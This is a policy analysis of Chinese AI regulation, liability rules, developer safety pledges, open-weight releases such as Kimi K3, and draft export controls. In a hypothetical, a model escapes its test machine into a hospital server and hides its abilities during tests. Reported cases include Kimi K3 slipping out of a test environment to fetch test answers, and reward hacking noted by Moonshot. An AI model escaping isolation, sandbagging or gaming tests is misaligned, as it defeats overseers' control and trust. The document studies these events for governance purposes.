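Ethics review is the closest thing China has to approval before training. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial rules that took effect on 1 December 2023. They require a company doing AI research in ethically sensitive areas to set up an ethics committee, which reviews projects before they start.

For a short list of riskier research, outside experts must then review the committee's decision, which is known as expert re-review. The local or sector authority organises this. Three entries on the 2023 list concern AI:

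- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks

This is a real check on research, and it can apply before a company has trained anything. But a frontier model with hacking skills does not clearly belong on the list, which has no threshold for computing power and no entry for cyberattack or weapons skills. Its developer could call it a general-purpose assistant, which might put it under the second entry because of what it could write about politics. The third entry would fit an agent built to run a chemical plant better than it would fit a model that might attack one.

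Even when a review takes place, the first reviewers belong to the company that wants to do the work. A committee that usually considers patient consent and discrimination, however capable, would need different experts to judge whether a test environment can contain a model.

### What a court would ask after an accident

The Supreme People's Court issued its 24-item opinion on 7 September 2026 as document 法发〔2026〕10号. According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, it is a judicial policy document, neither a law nor a formal judicial interpretation, but it carries considerable practical authority.

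Item 3 applies the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code unless another law imposes stricter liability. A hospital that sued a developer over an escaped agent would therefore generally have to prove the developer was at fault. Judges should consider how autonomous the system was, what risks it posed, and what precautions the developer took or could have taken.

The last factor could give voluntary advice some legal effect. TC260's third framework, published a week after the opinion, warns about models that escape from poorly isolated test environments. A developer that ignored the warning would have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen the danger. The hospital's lawyers would cite the framework, though a court need not treat it as the legal standard.

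The hospital would also need the developer's logs. Cheng Zijiao (2026) explains in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* that if a party refuses without good reason to produce documents or electronic data it holds, the court may accept the other side's claim that the evidence would have hurt the withholding party's case. This rule helps the hospital only if it already knows whose model it was.

For physical products such as self-driving cars, judges apply product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective. The legal scholar Sun Haoliang (2026) argues in *规则转译* that generative AI is different because it mainly produces digital information and does not directly injure anyone. This is reasonable for a chatbot that invents a scandal about someone, but less convincing for an agent that can switch off a hospital's equipment using only digital commands.

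#### Room for open-source developers

The court tells judges to consider how open and closed models differ in how far risks spread and how much control a developer has. Judges may find a provider of free, open-source code modules not liable if the provider publicly explained the modules' functions and safety risks, according to *以人为本智能向善* (People's Court Daily, 2026). Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, told Guangming Online that this relieves open-source publishers' worries about compliance (*开源创新能有多大容错空间？*, 2026).

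It is unclear whether the protection extends to a frontier model's weights. The rule refers to code modules and appears in the opinion's section on intellectual property, so a judge might not apply it to a cyberattack. If it does apply, a developer could strengthen its legal position by publishing a warning that its model can write attack code. The warning would help defenders prepare, but it would not stop an attacker from downloading the model.

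### Standards on managing risk

China's recommended standard on AI management systems, GB/T 45081-2024, adopts the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. It covers how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess and manage its risks, and review the results. A frontier developer could use it to make sure somebody is in charge of safety. But it does not set a limit on a model's hacking ability, so two companies could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

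China has a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025. It requires visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and supports a CAC rule that took effect on 1 September 2025, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Chinese officials can therefore impose a compulsory technical standard on AI companies when they have agreed on what to require. A label is much easier to specify than a safe level of autonomy, which may partly explain why the authorities made the labelling standard mandatory.

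### One model at four stages

Suppose a company in Chengdu builds a general-purpose model that can find unknown software flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out most of an intrusion by itself.

#### Training

Article 23 requires the company to protect its computers, including against data theft. The police, the CAC and MIIT share responsibility for enforcing this. If the research counts as ethically sensitive, the company's committee reviews it, and if the research is on the list, the local or sector authority also arranges outside experts. Under item 6 of the court's opinion, judges would generally accept the use of personal information that people had made public, as long as the use stayed within reasonable limits and those people had not objected.

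The company does not have to get a regulator's approval for the training run, or even report it. It also has no clear duty to test the model for hacking ability. TC260's advice to developers and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's warning levels are only recommendations, so the company may not learn that its model can hack until an engineer tries using it that way.

#### Internal use

Engineers now let the model search for flaws in the company's own products, and they have two days to report any it finds to MIIT. The model then leaves its test machine and enters a hospital's server.

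Article 27 requires the company to start its emergency plan, limit the damage and report the incident, within four hours if the incident is serious enough. The police can investigate the intrusion under Article 29. The company might answer that nobody there intended the intrusion, and China's general law on administrative penalties usually spares a party that can prove it was not at fault. Weak isolation would make it hard for the company to prove that.

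If the model had only hidden its ability during a test, none of these duties would clearly apply. Isolating the test, limiting the model's permissions and having a person approve dangerous steps are only recommendations from TC260 or CAICT's Hu Naying. The May guidelines on agents are not binding either.

#### Releasing the weights

The company then publishes the model's weights. The Interim Measures do not mention this step, so the company probably does not have to file anything with the CAC. It must not include malicious code in the release. Regulators could reasonably argue either way about whether a set of weights is a "network product". If it is, Article 24 also requires the company to repair security flaws and tell users about them.

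The release itself seems lawful unless officials treat the model as a tool made for intrusion or can show the company knew it was helping a particular attacker. The stricter release rules that Concordia AI and Z.AI proposed in November are voluntary.

Once the company publishes the model, a correction order can affect only the company's own download page. According to Phoenix, people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 600 million times and built over 170,000 derivative models from them. If the Chengdu model had even a small fraction of that uptake, no regulator could control it.

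#### The public chatbot

The strictest controls apply once the company wants to offer the model as a chatbot. The company must complete the CAC's filing, label what the chatbot produces, act against users it finds breaking the law, and delete banned content. If it does not delete the content, regulators can suspend the service.

The filing does not require a test of the model's hacking skill. If the CAC were still worried enough to withhold the filing number, it would keep the chatbot off the market, but anyone could still download the model. The company's duties increase as it gets closer to serving the Chinese public, although the danger existed from the first stage and became hardest to reverse at the third.

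### Proposals and the nearest rules

| Control | Who proposed it | Nearest existing rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before training | CASS drafters, for listed kinds of AI development | Ethics review, with expert re-review for listed research | The list has no entry for cyberattack or weapons skills and no computing threshold |
| Dangerous-capability tests | The scientists' dialogues; Shanghai AI Laboratory; Hu Naying | Security assessment for public chatbots | It tests content and refusals, not what a model can do |
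| Independent testing before release | Hu Naying | CAC checks on chatbots; certification of listed products under Article 25 | Neither clearly covers the release of weights, and neither has a pass mark for dangerous abilities |
| Protection of weights | Hu Naying | Network protection under Article 23 | No specific level of protection for the weights of a dangerous model |
| Incident reporting | TC260; Hu Naying; the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng | Article 27 and the CAC's deadlines | Escapes that cause no damage, and deception in tests, may not count |
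| Power to halt or recall | Scientists, for a shutdown; Shanghai AI Laboratory, for a suspension | Correction orders under Article 58; suspension of public services | No ability or test result triggers a halt, and nobody can recall published weights |

Incident reporting is the closest to complete. The CAC already has deadlines, local offices and penalties for it, and would mainly need to add escapes and serious test results to the events that companies report. Approval before training is the furthest from complete, because the existing ethics review starts inside the company and relies on other laws for penalties.

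Existing law provides a better basis for independent testing than Chinese debates about AI usually suggest. Article 25 already requires qualified institutions to certify or test key network equipment and specialised security products before anyone may sell them. The CAC and other departments set the list of covered products and could perhaps add models marketed for finding software flaws. Regulators can suspend a business that sells an untested product. General-purpose models would be harder to cover, and the testers would need a mandatory standard to test against.

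A mandatory standard would be useful even without Article 25, since nobody may provide a service that fails one. Officials could write one on isolating hacking tests more quickly than the legislature could pass a general AI law. But rules on products and services are a weak basis for controlling a model that a company neither sells nor offers to anyone, and a statute would be a much safer one. The NDRC promised in July to speed up work on an AI law, according to a headline in Merits & Tree's monthly, and Wang repeated the promise four months later.

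### Can regulators act without a specific rule?

An expert on Chinese regulation might find this table too legalistic, because Beijing can stop a dangerous model without a clause about dangerous models. Officials can call in a chief executive, delay a filing or ask an app store to remove a product, and few Chinese companies would challenge them in court.

The AI cases from 2026 give this only limited support. Mills reports that in April the CAC had local authorities issue warnings and correction orders to Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI for failing to label AI-generated content. All three are ByteDance products, so regulators were willing to act against one of China's largest technology companies. But they were enforcing a specific rule backed by a mandatory standard, and the reported measures did not include removing the apps.

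The CAC's wider campaign against AI products also seems to have been largely about content. In its first stage, the agency removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree. The criminal courts have gone further than the CAC, using older law. In January, an appeal court heard what Merits & Tree's January issue calls the country's first case of an AI service provider receiving a criminal sentence over pornographic content. An AI provider can therefore be tried under existing law, though this case also concerned content its product generated.

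In a better precedent from outside AI, officials stretched an existing rule to cover a danger they cared about, then rewrote it. In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the CAC's cybersecurity review office opened an investigation into the company and stopped it from registering new users. Soon afterwards, the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The review rules then in force mainly covered purchases by operators of critical infrastructure, and the CAC did not explicitly add foreign share listings until a revision that took effect in February 2022.

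They could probably do the same to a frontier developer. If the CAC learned that a model in Chengdu had hacked a hospital and told the company to switch it off, the company would almost certainly comply, even though Article 61 contains no power of suspension. The lack of that power therefore matters less in China than it would in a country where companies routinely sue their regulators.

The Didi case helps much less with the other gaps. Didi's listing was public, and its app was on millions of phones. A laboratory can train and use a dangerous model without any comparable public sign, so officials would depend on the company to tell them. They would also have to recognise the danger from a test result before any damage occurred, which requires skills that the CAC has had little reason to develop. Removing Didi's app from the stores stopped new users from getting it, but if a developer had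 already published its model's weights, an order would come too late to stop others from getting them.

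## What Chinese developers promise, test and release

Chinese law requires little of developers before they publish a model's weights, so much depends on what companies choose to do. By late 2026 most of the big developers had promised to test their models for danger, but they had published few results. One had deliberately made a model worse at hacking before releasing it openly.

### The industry pledge of December 2024

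The AI Industry Alliance of China is an industry group that CAICT leads. Seventeen companies signed its first pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Z.AI (then called Zhipu) and ByteDance's cloud business. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, was not among them. The companies promised to:

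- name a leader responsible for safety, set up a specialist team and define "risk baselines"
- have experts attack each model in tests before its release or update
- protect training data and users' data
- check their infrastructure for weaknesses and prepare for incidents
- tell the public what a model can do, where it fails and what risks it carries
- study frontier safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots

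The promise on testing lists some priorities for large models: understanding, reasoning, decision-making, and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. It does not list hacking or weapons, so a company could keep the promise by checking that its model gives sound legal advice. The pledge also calls for "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects but does not describe any.

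AI Frontiers finds the pledge very similar to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. MLex (2025) reported that more Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments in February 2025.

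Seoul signatories promise to publish a safety framework, to define the level at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below that level. The Chinese pledge has no equivalent of this last promise, which is the most important difference between the two texts. A company that signed it could find that its model helps people make a pathogen, record the result, and release the model without breaking the pledge.

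The pledge also does not provide for any check on compliance. The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text names no auditor and sets no deadline or penalty. The evidence on what happened next is weak. According to a reader's comment at AI Frontiers, DeepSeek and other large companies disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the pledge. The reader also says that a supposed second round of commitments was only the alliance's plan for future work, which companies had not yet been asked to sign. CAICT has the skills to check the companies' accounts, but it would be judging members of an alliance it leads.

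### What outsiders can find out

The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers' published policies with the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, developers should set measurable limits on the risk they will accept, explain how those limits affect their decisions, and leave a margin for error. By late 2025, the institute had described frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, often critically, but had found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba Cloud. The comparison did not include Moonshot.

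Z.AI's position has since changed somewhat, because it co-wrote the voluntary November 2026 framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI.

This comparison arguably favors Western companies. European and Californian law both push developers to write such documents, whereas a Chinese company submits its safety assessment to the CAC in private. Chinese companies also tend to describe safety in terms of engineering. In July 2026, MiniMax told 界面 that it has people confirm an agent's key operations, shows users the model's reasoning and runs regular attack tests. DeepSeek may therefore test for dangerous abilities even though it has no public framework.

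The objection is fair, but the private channel does not fill the gap, since the CAC assesses content and refusals. A framework is useful mainly because it lets outsiders know in advance which test result would make a company stop. Under Meta's 2025 framework, for example, the company stops development if a model could uniquely enable a complete catastrophic scenario. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it has such a threshold.

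Western frameworks are not especially good either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would have reached only 54%. Many of the frameworks say only that the company "may consider" serious steps such as a pause, and their measures against loss of control are mostly plans for research. The scores measure what the documents promise, which may differ from what engineers do. The difference in safety between American and Chinese developers may therefore be smaller than their documents suggest, though it could also be larger.

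Moonshot has no framework but has published some useful information. In its technical report on Kimi K3, published on 27 July 2026, Moonshot warns that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may try "reward hacking", getting a good score without properly doing the task. 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案* (2026) reports that agents' unexpected actions repeatedly crashed the core of the operating system in early experiments. Moonshot then moved the agents into small virtual machines with stronger isolation. Regulators would want to know about problems like these, but no rule clearly obliged Moonshot to report them.

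### Three open models in one summer

Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 brought open-weight models close to the frontier. In *从技术变革到全球治理*, an essay for a Beijing reading club, Zhou Li (2026) celebrates them as a collective breakthrough for China and gives their sizes. The cyber results in the table come from different tests, so they aren't a sound basis for ranking the models.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Reported cyber ability |
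|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | 32% on ExploitBench, against 76% for the best American model |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | About 1.6 trillion | Zhou gives no cyber score, but puts its coding near the best closed models |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | 743 billion | 84.5 on part of CyberGym, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos 5 |

The most careful of the three tests was a joint one by UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest American models reached it on an average of 20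 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for Z.AI's earlier GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. A real network would be harder to attack, since the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

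Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers observed the model's behavior directly, so this finding does not depend on Western forms of disclosure. It also does not show that American models refuse more reliably, because the institutes had switched off the safeguards present in those models' public versions to measure their full ability.

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July, the institutes published their results on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. For eleven days, people could use the model but Moonshot could still have withdrawn it. A Chinese regulator that wanted to test open models before their weights were released could use an interval like this without asking developers to change their plans much.

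### The dispute over Kimi K3's escape

On 7 August the American security company Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment. Frontier Security ran the test using free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, though some reports made the result sound like the institute's own finding. The model found a route to an outside website and fetched the answers to the test. It did not try to break into other companies' sites, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

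Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, argued that the model lacked the guardrails it needed. The British institute called the company's account "inaccurate and irresponsible" and blamed how Frontier Security had set up the software. Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings (每日经济新闻).

Both accounts can be partly true. Somebody had left a gap in the isolation, and the model used it to get around the task. The incident is much less serious than the Hugging Face break-in, but it comes from the same tendency to pursue a goal by any available means. It is also a poor basis for comparing Chinese and American developers, since models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all gone beyond the limits of their tests in the preceding weeks.

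Moonshot declined to comment to the Chinese newspaper, which reported no response from any Chinese authority. Officials do not seem to have responded elsewhere either. By contrast, *Qiushi*'s website had published a commentary on the OpenAI case within days. The newspaper quoted Wang Tiezhen, formerly of Hugging Face, who saw no attacking behaviour in Kimi K3's actions but still wanted independent auditors in place before models become more capable.

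The government had reacted warmly to the model itself. Two days after its launch, the Beijing Municipal Government published *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) on the city's English-language website.

### Why Beijing likes open weights

Officials most often cite access as the reason for open models. A university in Kenya or a factory in Brazil can run an open model on its own servers without paying for a licence, and can keep its data on site. Zhou says that using one through its developer's service costs a fraction as much as using a comparable closed American model, in some cases less than a tenth.

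Another argument for open models is that outsiders can inspect them. In July Z.AI said real security comes from openness, not closure (界面). Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in supports this. Under Chinese standards, outside bodies and security researchers would also test and audit open models, according to The Straits Times.

The third reason is influence. Xi said in Shanghai in July that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes that week as an argument between Washington and Beijing over whose models other countries should use. Countries that build services on Chinese models will probably take more interest in Chinese standards. Zhou adds that Europeans are adopting Chinese open models partly to depend less on a single American supplier.

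Companies have a more practical motive for publishing a model's weights, since this lets other firms serve customers that the developer cannot. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. American chip controls strengthen this motive by keeping Chinese developers short of computing power.

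### What the government gives up

Open release is hard to reconcile with Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control, because nobody can recall published weights. Two things limit the danger for now. Attackers gain little from an open model that is weaker than the tools they already have, and in July Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models. Kimi K3's weights also fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, so an attacker would need a rack of specialised chips or a cloud company willing to rent them out. Cloud companies could therefore do some of the monitoring that the developer no longer can. But GLM-5.3 is about a quarter of the size, and developers keep finding ways to put the same ability into smaller models.

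Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is true of organisations with a security team, but many old systems are neglected because nobody is responsible for them, and an attacker with the same model may be the first to examine them. The balance between attack and defence probably depends less on the model than on how quickly people install patches.

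Moonshot's own results are the strongest evidence against judging an open model by what it can do on release day. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Kimi K3 with much more training. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, while a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without special precautions solved 90.5%. Anyone can download the Kimi K3 weights that Moonshot started from. Few people have the money and skill to repeat the extra training, but a government or a large company might.

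### Signs of second thoughts since September

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the version it planned to release, on 23 October. It said it had removed hacking material from the training data and practice tasks but kept ordinary coding. It did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This is the clearest case so far of a Chinese developer giving up some of a model's ability for safety, and of a developer publishing a test that shows how much it gave up.

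After Moonshot trimmed its hacking skills, the model still solved 81% of the tasks, keeping about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Skill at finding flaws seems to come largely from skill at coding, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so an attacker could download that model instead. One company's restraint therefore achieves little, which is a good argument for a rule that covers every company.

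Moonshot's standard also depends on what its rivals release. A developer that promises only not to push the frontier forward may release more dangerous models each time a rival does. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in several Western frameworks, which measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that developers' standards could all fall together.

Official concern may have influenced Moonshot, but the evidence is weak. Two ministries proposed export controls on AI hacking tools only a week before the announcement, and Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before then. Foreign scrutiny is at least as likely an explanation, given the August dispute and a White House accusation in July that the company had used banned Nvidia chips.

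#### The draft export controls

On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of exports that are banned or need a licence. Companies could not export technology for generating and mutating malicious software, and they would need a licence to export AI for finding software flaws. The ministries say their aims include preventing loss of control and the improper spread of technology, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

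Unlike TC260's frameworks, the draft sets numerical thresholds for powerful models. Its criteria for large-model technology include 10²⁶ computing operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten in certain assessments. Kimi K3 meets the parameter threshold. However, these thresholds are for deciding what may be exported, and nobody has proposed using them to decide what developers must test in China.

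The draft contains a large exception for open weights. It does not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open source or academic papers, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A Chinese security firm might therefore need a licence to sell a flaw-finding system to one bank in Singapore, while a model with similar capabilities that is already online remains available to everyone. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) cites Z.AI's model as an example.

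It is less clear whether a developer would need permission to publish a new model. If officials treated the first upload as an export, the catalogue would become China's first real control on releasing weights. Otherwise, a company could escape the controls by publishing. Researchers at large Chinese laboratories were already asking for guidance on whether the rules cover models they train or run on foreign companies' servers abroad.

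The draft would also change companies' incentives, because its large-model controls cover moving restricted technology abroad but not selling foreigners access through an app or programming interface. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that this reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access overseas. Developers who followed that preference would keep their best weights in China, where they could still monitor users and switch a model off.

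Safety would then improve as a by-product of protecting Chinese technology, though China might lose the influence that its open models have won. Officials have not said that they want this. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and early that month the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng was still promising to encourage open development.
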